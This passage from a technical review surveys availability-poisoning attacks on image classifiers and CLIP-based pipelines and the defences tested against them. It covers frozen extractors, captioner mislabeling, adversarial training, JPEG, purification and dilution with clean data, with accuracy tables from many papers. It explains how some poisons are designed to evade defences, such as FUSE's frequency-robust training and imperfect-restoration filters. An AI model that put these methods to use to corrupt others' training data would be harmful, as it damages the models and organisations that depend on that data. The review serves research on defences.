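The company needs the least computation if it freezes the whole network and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared this with the alternatives in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, using sample-wise error-minimising noise on all of CIFAR-10. The two feature extractors they used had been pretrained on images without labels.

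| Trainer's method | CIFAR-10 extractor, clean | CIFAR-10 extractor, poisoned | ImageNet extractor, clean | ImageNet extractor, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no extractor | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.42% | 18.89% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 95.22% | 68.79% | 95.09% | 66.05% |
| Extractor frozen | 89.71% | 82.16% | 93.03% | 85.15% |

Freezing the ImageNet extractor lowered the trainer's accuracy by two points on clean data and raised it by 19 points on poisoned data. The poisoner in this experiment knew the model, its weights and the training data, so the attack's weak result wasn't due to a wrong guess about the trainer. A linear classifier trained on frozen features can use a pattern only if those features already reflect it.

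Their other experiments suggest that features are much easier to poison than images. They added 1,500 poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones instead of perturbing existing images. When they inserted poisoned feature vectors directly, accuracy with the ImageNet extractor fell by 43 points. When they produced normal-looking images with similar features and then removed the obvious outliers, it fell by about 7 points. CLIP's image encoder gave almost the same results, with drops of 43 and 7 points from a clean accuracy of 92.30%.

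One for All is designed to move CLIP's image embeddings, so it could still work well against a company that used CLIP as its frozen extractor. Lu and colleagues did not test One for All or any other label-agnostic method. Its success would probably depend on whether the embeddings of pictures with the same label move in the same direction.

Prompt learning is another way to adapt CLIP. The trainer keeps both encoders fixed and uses a handful of labelled pictures per class to adjust the vectors that stand for words such as "a photo of a". Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, made perturbations specifically against this process and then developed a countermeasure. For each picture, the countermeasure produces several altered copies of both the image and the prompt, and trains on the pair that CLIP matches worst. The prompt must then work across many versions of the picture, and a faint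 perturbation is less likely to survive in all of them.

Across seven datasets with error-minimising perturbations, A3 averaged 82.43%, compared with 65.47% for CoCoOp, an ordinary prompt-learning method. These scores combine accuracy on the classes used in training with accuracy on new classes. CoCoOp's score is still far above chance because CLIP can classify many pictures without further training. The company could also skip training on the photographer's pictures and use CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which the perturbations can't affect.

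Zhao and colleagues point out that error-minimising noise assumes one class label per image, whereas larger vision-language models, which answer in sentences when asked about pictures, are fine-tuned on images together with text. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* suggests that these models' broad training and size may also make them more resistant to existing methods.

### When a vision-language model writes the labels

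So far the trainer's labels have been correct. If a vision-language model labels the pictures, perturbations can harm training by causing mislabeling, even if the perturbations create no shortcut.

Developers of image generators commonly train on captions written by vision-language models. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators. Of those released since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every one with documented training data used such captions.

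They perturbed pictures of one concept, with a budget of 16/255, so that a captioning model would describe another, for example a statue as a cat. Three openly available captioners made the intended mistake on 71% to 73% of pictures from one collection and 89% to 93% from another. Image generators trained on the pictures and the wrong captions usually failed to draw the affected concepts, and a request for a cat could produce a statue.

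Perturbations made for one captioner worked on other captioners less than 1% of the time. With a version designed to transfer, commercial services from Microsoft and Google miscaptioned 42% and 45% of the pictures. Wu and colleagues then trained generators only on pictures that a service had miscaptioned. The generated images failed to show the requested concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's, compared with about 9% for an unpoisoned generator. The headline figure of "over 73%" therefore comes from generators trained after the unsuccessfully perturbed pictures had been removed.

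This route depends less on guessing the trainer's labels. When the attack on the open captioners worked, the captions were almost unrelated to the original picture, and rewording the request made little difference. A label taken from such a caption would describe the wrong picture, whether the company wanted the breed or the setting. It would be right only by coincidence, such as when both pictures were taken indoors.

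Wu and colleagues did not train a classifier. Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment, in which accuracy recovered, is a reason to expect a different result from one. In that experiment, the network that supplied the labels and the one that learned from them were both classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, so they probably responded to similar features. An image generator given statues captioned as cats mostly learns what the statues look like. A pet classifier could resemble either case, depending on how similar its features are to the captioner's.

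The error rate also matters. If a service mislabels 45% of the photographer's dogs as cats and 45% of her cats as dogs, most labels are still correct, so a network that learns the more common label for each animal will classify clean pictures correctly. At the open captioners' error rates, most labels would be wrong, and the same network would learn to label dogs as cats unless the company had enough correctly labelled pictures from elsewhere.

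## Tests of defences

Because the trainer acts last, a company with a few hundred clean, labelled pictures of its own can try several defences on the photographer's pictures and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. A poison should therefore be judged by its result against the best defence. Most defences also lower accuracy on clean data, so that result should be compared with clean training under the same defence.

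### Defences against the label-agnostic methods

*Unlearnable Clusters* reports results for four simple defences on Pets. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels by area. Cutout blanks out a square, and Gaussian smoothing blurs the whole picture. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures.

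| Defence | Clusters, ImageNet surrogate | Clusters, CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Mixup | 14.34% | 11.96% |
| CutMix | 14.50% | 6.21% |
| Cutout | 12.35% | 12.29% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 24.26% | 18.59% |

All four defences left the network far below the 62.31% accuracy of clean training without a defence. Smoothing helped most, probably because averaging neighbouring pixels weakens the fine detail in a pattern. The CLIP surrogate had an advantage when no defence was used, but the two surrogates did equally well with Cutout.

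The shortcut account explains why Mixup does so little. If Mixup blends pictures $i$ and $j$ with weight $\lambda$, the new picture contains the pattern

$$\lambda\,\delta_i+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_j$$

and its label is the same blend of the two labels. A linear model that can read the label from each pattern can also read the blended label from the blended pattern, so the shortcut stays intact.

Chen and colleagues tested One for All, their text-guided generator, with the 20 new labels. Besides Mixup and smoothing, they tried orthogonal projection, a defence aimed at linearly separable poison. The trainer fits a linear model to the perturbed pictures, treats its weights as the directions in which the poison lies, and removes those directions from every picture before training the real network. These are averages over the five datasets:

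| Trainer's network | Clean pictures, no defence | No defence | Mixup | Gaussian smoothing | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| VGG16 | 53.4% | 12.9% | 20.2% | 18.3% | 8.6% |
| Vision transformer | 42.5% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Chen and colleagues write that Mixup increased accuracy by 45.92%, which is a relative increase. Average accuracy across the three networks rose from 15.5% to 21.2%. The best result was 34.10%, for ResNet-18 on Flowers, compared with 75.67% for clean training.

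They attribute the failure of projection to One for All's perturbations not being linearly separable. That would explain why projection didn't help, but not why ResNet-18 lost more than half of its remaining accuracy. Projection may also have removed useful content. Their table doesn't include a run on clean pictures with the same projection, which would show how much.

Ma and colleagues tested T2UE, which generates noise from text descriptions, against Cutout, Mixup and AutoAugment (a learned mix of distortions). Across four versions of the noise, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 9.98% and 14.35%, compared with 83% to 86% for clean images under the same augmentations. CIFAR-100 accuracy never exceeded 2.06%, compared with 50% to 57% for clean images. In these tests too, the text descriptions named the classes the trainer used.

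The label-agnostic methods have been tested only against weaker defences. None of these tests includes adversarial training, JPEG compression or purification, the defences that work best on label-specific poisons.

### Adversarial training

The rest of the evidence on processing comes from poisons made with the trainer's labels, and it may not carry over. The broadest comparison is by Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these results:

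| Training images | No defence | Mixup | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.86% | 95.46% | 89.57% | 82.40% |
| Error-minimising | 32.53% | 54.19% | 89.31% | 82.12% |
| Robust error-minimising | 18.91% | 23.27% | 34.45% | 80.04% |
| Adversarial | 12.45% | 33.27% | 85.67% | 81.10% |
| Mosaics | 21.47% | 22.76% | 85.67% | 79.33% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 14.15% | 72.94% | 82.83% |
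| One-pixel | 27.24% | 37.56% | 20.10% | 72.14% |
| CUDA | 21.89% | 21.75% | 48.58% | 21.94% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 16.03% | 32.21% | 29.42% |

One-pixel poison changes a single pixel in the same way in every image of a class. Huang, Styborski and colleagues developed imperfect restoration themselves, building on CUDA's class-wise filters.

In adversarial training, the trainer searches at each step for the small change $\mu$ that most increases the loss on each picture, and then trains on the changed picture. Let $\rho$ be the largest change allowed to any pixel, called the radius. If the poisoner's budget is no larger than $\rho$, then for a clean picture $x$ and its poisoned version $x'=x+\delta$,

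$$\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\mu\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal L(f_\theta(x'+\mu),y)$$

because $\mu=-\delta$, which restores the clean picture, is one of the changes the trainer considers. A network that does well on the worst change must also do well on the clean original. This holds whatever labels the poisoner had in mind, so it applies to One for All as much as to error-minimising noise.

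Reaching a low loss is difficult, and it gets harder as the radius grows. One for All and T2UE have a budget of 8/255, but the original cluster patterns had 16/255, so a trainer would need twice the radius for this guarantee to hold against the cluster patterns. Experimenters usually choose a smaller radius than the guarantee requires. Huang, Styborski and colleagues used 4/255, half the usual poisoning budget, and still recovered most of the accuracy lost to four of the poisons in the table.

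The radius used in adversarial training can matter a great deal. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) reports that models trained on its poison reached 22.55% accuracy with a radius of 2/255 and 76.96% with 4/255. Poisoners using this method could respond by including adversarial training in the game they solve. A version made for a radius of 4/255 limited accuracy at that radius to 52.79%, and robust error-minimising noise made for the same radius limited it to 44.91%. Training on clean data gave 89.82%.

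In Huang, Styborski and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and about eight on 100 classes of ImageNet. It also took roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because their search ran for ten steps per batch and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested adversarial training on their Bayes-error poison, which makes classes overlap, and accuracy rose from 28.12% to 74.5%. They conclude that the poison still makes the model largely unusable, because ordinary training on clean images gives about 95%. But some of that gap arises because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. In the other studies, models adversarially trained on clean images reached 85% to 90%, which would put the harm from the poison at about 10 to 15 points.

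### Augmentation and compression

Augmentation takes much less compute but is generally weaker. With Mixup, accuracy was below 35% on six of the eight poisons in the table. CutMix raised accuracy on one-pixel poison from 27.24% to 85.27%, presumably because the pasted rectangle often covers the poison pixel or brings in one from another class.

UEraser (2023) is a stronger kind of augmentation. It makes several heavily distorted copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss, much as A3 later did for prompt learning. A pattern therefore has to remain effective under the distortion that weakens it most. The extra copies add computation, but a handful of random distortions takes less than a ten-step search.

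Image Shortcut Squeezing (2023) removes information from each picture once, before training. Converting to greyscale discards patterns that exist only as differences between colours. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves from broad to fine, and rounds the strength of each wave. At low quality, the rounding sets most weak, fine waves to zero, which removes much of a faint pattern because it consists largely of such waves.

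With greyscale and JPEG at quality 10, accuracy reached at least 79% on five of the eight poisons in the table, compared with 82.40% on clean images. This compression takes almost no computation, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than eleven points. For most poisons, it accounted for almost all of the accuracy lost after compression.

Results on larger images are harder to interpret. On 100 classes of ImageNet, greyscale and JPEG compression lowered clean accuracy from 77.66% to 71.58%. Accuracy was 67.52% with robust error-minimising noise, but only 41.18% with ordinary error-minimising noise and 24.22% with adversarial poison. The last two figures can't be fairly compared with the clean result, because those perturbations took so long to compute that the training sets were a fifth of the size.

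Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested compression at several qualities and added a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail directly. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

| Training images | JPEG quality 10 | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.24% | 86.09% | 87.90% |
| Error-minimising | 81.93% | 69.07% | 25.48% |
| Mosaics | 82.03% | 76.57% | 57.48% |
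| Ren and colleagues' method | 59.53% | 56.25% | 54.62% |
| Game-theoretic generator | 78.88% | 71.26% | 43.38% |
| FUSE | 54.56% | 25.41% | 10.98% |

Lighter compression preserves more of the image content but also more of the poison. A trainer with some clean test images can choose the compression quality by trying several settings.

The low-pass filter without JPEG raised accuracy on the mosaics from 13.54% to 54.16%, so their coarse blocks depend partly on fine detail, perhaps at the edges. The filter lowered accuracy by about four points on clean CIFAR-10 and by 13 on clean CIFAR-100, evidently because telling apart 100 classes in tiny pictures depends more on the detail that the filter removes.

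### Purification

Purification processes images before training to remove perturbations. Compression is a crude form, and more elaborate methods use a model that has learned what images look like.

D-VAE (2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. When the code's capacity is tightly limited, the network keeps what matters most for the reconstruction and tends to lose faint patterns. AVATAR (2023) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It adds enough random noise to a picture to drown out the pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. This requires a diffusion model trained on similar pictures, and many passes through it for every image.

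Cai and colleagues tested D-VAE, orthogonal projection and AN-SDA, which they describe as detection-based purification, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

| Training images | No defence | D-VAE | AN-SDA | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.66% | 93.29% | 92.76% | 90.16% |
| Error-minimising | 10.16% | 91.42% | 88.01% | 65.17% |
| Mosaics | 13.54% | 91.20% | 64.34% | 87.99% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 91.77% | 80.20% | 13.03% |
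| One-pixel | 15.56% | 88.95% | 78.83% | 87.94% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 12.23% | 25.07% | 10.50% |

D-VAE was the best defence against the four older poisons. When it was applied to both poisoned and clean images, training on the poisoned images gave accuracy within five points of training on the clean ones. Applying it to clean images lowered accuracy by less than a point and a half. Orthogonal projection restored most of the accuracy lost to the mosaics but almost none of that lost to autoregressive noise, as expected from a defence that uses a linear model to find the poison. D-VAE's consistency is valuable because the trainer does not usually know which poison is present.

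A much simpler defence, averaging the images, might be enough against the cluster patterns. Huang, Styborski and colleagues exclude noise that is identical across a class from their comparison because averaging the class's images reveals it. *Unlearnable Clusters* also adds one fixed pattern to many images. Suppose a cluster has 400 images, and a given pixel's value varies between them with a standard deviation of 60. In the average image, that variation shrinks to about $60/\sqrt{400}=3$, while the pattern keeps its full strength of up to 16. The remaining content would be a smooth blur, fairly easy to separate from a detailed pattern.

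The company doesn't know the photographer's clusters, but it could make its own with CLIP and average the pictures in each. If its clusters only partly matched hers, each average would contain a weakened mixture of her patterns. Testing this would take very little computation. Averaging should not work on One for All, which gives each picture a different perturbation.

### Poisons designed to survive defences

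Two papers, from 2024 and 2026, respond to these defences. Cai and colleagues started from the weakness to low-pass filtering. If the poison lies mostly in fine detail, a trainer can throw that detail away and learn from the broad shapes. Their generator therefore has to make the poison work in every range of detail. At each training step, it faces a random gap in the spectrum:

1. Convert the perturbed picture into waves with a Fourier transform, and delete a random band of them.
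2. Convert the rest back into a picture, and adjust the perturbation so that a surrogate can still predict the label.
3. Reward perturbations whose energy is spread over many frequencies. The measure is the entropy $-\sum P\log P$, where $P$ is the share of energy at each frequency.

A further term makes the surrogate's predictions from the coarse and fine parts of the image agree. Random deletion mattered most. Without it, accuracy after low-pass filtering was 57.35%, compared with 10.13% for the full method and 90.41% for clean images.

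The method, FUSE, kept accuracy at or below 25.07% in all augmentation, adversarial training and purification tests on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave 10.80%, compared with 84.99% on clean images. FUSE's perturbation budget is 8/255, so the low accuracy presumably means that adversarial training used a smaller radius or that the network failed to fit its own adversarial examples.

Strong JPEG compression was a more successful defence. Cai and colleagues write that accuracy stays near random guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities, but at quality 10 it was 54.56%. This was still much lower than the accuracy of a network trained on clean images.

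Starting from pretrained weights also limited the damage from poisoning. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of CLIP's image encoder on CIFAR-10. FUSE lowered accuracy from 90.52% to 86.24%, while five older poisons lowered it by less than a percentage point. Even the model fine-tuned on FUSE-poisoned data beat CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 79.21%.

Huang, Styborski and colleagues took a different approach. CUDA blurs each class with its own random filter, which produces a poison that JPEG compression can't remove but also visibly degrades the pictures. Their method first applies the CUDA filter and then tries to undo it. For each class $c$, it finds the weights that best predict every original pixel $y$ from the patch $\eta$ of blurred pixels around it:

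$$\hat\alpha_c=\arg\min_{\alpha}\sum_{i,j}\big(y_{cij}-\alpha^{\top}\eta_{cij}\big)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the pictures in the class and $j$ over the pixels. These weights form a second filter, which sharpens the pictures but cannot restore them completely. The remaining distortion differs from class to class and serves as the shortcut. The distortion depends on what each picture shows, so there is no fixed pattern to average out.

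The restored pictures were a stronger poison than the blurred ones in most tests. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy was 1.98% without a defence, 4.14% with greyscale and JPEG, and 22.10% with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training was the most successful defence, with an accuracy of 43.24%, compared with 90.55% when it was used on clean images.

The filters have no cap on how far they can change a pixel, so comparing them with poisons limited to 8/255 isn't fair. On a standard similarity score, where identical pictures get 1, the restored pictures scored 0.775 and CUDA scored 0.561, so the photographer's customers might well notice the changes. The results are also limited because the other poisons and the defences in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier and don't include D-VAE.

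Both methods also need class labels. Imperfect restoration might be easier to adapt, because the photographer could make a filter for each of CLIP's groups without a surrogate. The groups would still have to predict the company's labels.

### Dilution with clean data

A company rarely gets all its pictures from one photographer, and clean pictures from other sources act as a defence. They don't contain the poison pattern, so a network has to learn their content to classify them. What it learns also works on clean test pictures.

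Huang, Styborski and colleagues measured this with eight poisons on CIFAR-10, and trained separate networks on the clean part alone. The table shows three of the eight:

| Share of images poisoned | Clean part alone | Error-minimising added | Adversarial added | Imperfect restoration added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.38% | 94.02% | 92.57% | 93.07% |
| 40% | 91.74% | 92.72% | 91.16% | 92.56% |
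| 60% | 87.84% | 90.71% | 90.72% | 89.89% |
| 80% | 77.36% | 85.75% | 88.11% | 85.70% |
| 100% | – | 32.53% | 12.45% | 10.39% |

Nearly all the harm appears as the poisoned share of the training set rises from 80% to 100%. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* likewise states that earlier poisons fail when a tenth of the data is clean. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested 32 mixtures of clean and poisoned images, and in 31 of them the network performed better than one trained on the clean images alone. An attacker who controls less than the whole training set would therefore gain nothing from these poisons.

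The results also look bad for owners. When 80% of the images were poisoned, those images added 8 to 11 points, so the network was learning something from them. Huang, Styborski and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as similar and conclude that a subset can still be made unlearnable, which is hard to reconcile with a gain that large.

Their clean-only figure of 77.36%, from 10,000 images, may be too low, though. The original work on error-minimising noise reported 84.30% from the same number of clean images, and Yu and colleagues reported 82.6% from half as many. Training for a fixed number of passes gives a small dataset fewer updates, which could explain the difference. Against 84.30%, the gain would be only one to four points.

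The main exception is the mixing experiment by Zhang, Sun and colleagues:

| Training data, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images, clean | 95.12% |
| The clean half alone | 91.16% |
| The clean half plus a half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| The clean half plus a half with Bayes-error perturbations | 69.68% |

Here the network trained on both halves did 21.5 percentage points worse than the one trained on the clean half alone. The paper gives the difference as "over 30%", which is relative to 69.68%.

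The result may also overstate what the method usually achieves. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report an average advantage of 8% over error-minimising noise across all the mixtures they tried. The advantage in this mixture was 23 points, so it must have been much smaller in others.

Overlap could plausibly do more harm than a shortcut. A shortcut is absent from the clean pictures, so it doesn't interfere with learning from them. But if the poisoner makes dogs resemble cats and the trainer labels them "dog", those pictures conflict with the clean pictures of cats. However, Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poison also adds features of the wrong class, and it did almost no harm in the mixtures above, so another team needs to replicate the Bayes-error result.

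It also assumes that the poisoner has the labels, and the mathematical argument for mixtures assumes that she can use the trainer's clean images to compute her perturbations. But the photographer doesn't know what else the company has collected.

There is less evidence on dilution for the label-agnostic methods. *Unlearnable Clusters* perturbs every picture of some pet breeds and leaves the other breeds clean. The perturbed breeds contributed almost nothing. But the experiment doesn't cover the more likely situation, in which the company has clean pictures of beagles from somebody else as well as the photographer's perturbed ones.

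Ma and colleagues mixed perturbed and clean images within each class. With 20% of CIFAR-100 perturbed, accuracy was 52.68% with class-wise noise and 49.90% with sample-wise noise, compared with 65.98% for clean data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.46% with class-wise noise and 82.65% with sample-wise noise, while Huang, Styborski and colleagues got 92.38% by training on only the clean 80%. If the two training recipes are comparable, including the T2UE-perturbed images lowered accuracy by about 10 to 13 percentage points compared with leaving them out.

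A reason to doubt this is that Ma and colleagues' table lists the network as ResNet-50, while their text gives ResNet-18. The clean figures match their ResNet-18 results, and their ResNet-50 reached only 85.56% on clean CIFAR-10. If they used ResNet-50 for the mixtures, the change of network could explain part of the drop.

### Filters for mismatched images and texts

A company could instead try to find the poisoned images and discard or relabel them. Several recent filters do this for models trained on captioned images by looking for captions that don't match their images.

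*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents OTCCLIP, a defence that replaces captions while CLIP is training. OTCCLIP divides an image into patches and a caption into words or parts of words, then finds the way of matching the two sets that gives the smallest total difference. Each image then gets the caption with the smallest total difference from a random pool. The tested attacks pair images with captions that name the wrong thing, so a better-fitting caption breaks up the false pairing. Attack success fell to 0% in most cases.

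The photographer's dog photos are correctly labelled "dog", so there is no wrong caption to replace. Swapping the caption for another one about a dog would make no difference, because the pattern would still predict "dog".

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against poisons whose captions look plausible. Its premise is that a small set of poisoned examples can redirect a model only if they reinforce one another, which leaves traces across the dataset. It measures six such traces, including whether phrases recur with otherwise different pictures and whether examples with similar images also have similar texts. It ranks all examples on each measure and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and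 it also removed data from datasets with no poison.

Those attacks aim for one particular wrong output and affect a small share of the data. Availability poisoning may perturb every picture, in which case none stands out in a ranking. Text-based measures would also have little information to use, since a label such as "dog" recurs on thousands of pictures in an ordinary classification dataset.

One for All pushes a picture of a horse away from the text "horse", so a filter that uses CLIP to check the similarity between picture and label could flag it, even though the label is correct. If the filter then replaced the label with a better match, it would introduce an error. T2UE pulls each picture towards its own description, so its pictures should pass the same check more easily than clean ones.

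If the company discards every picture that fails the check, it avoids the poison but also stops training on the photographer's pictures, which is what she wanted.
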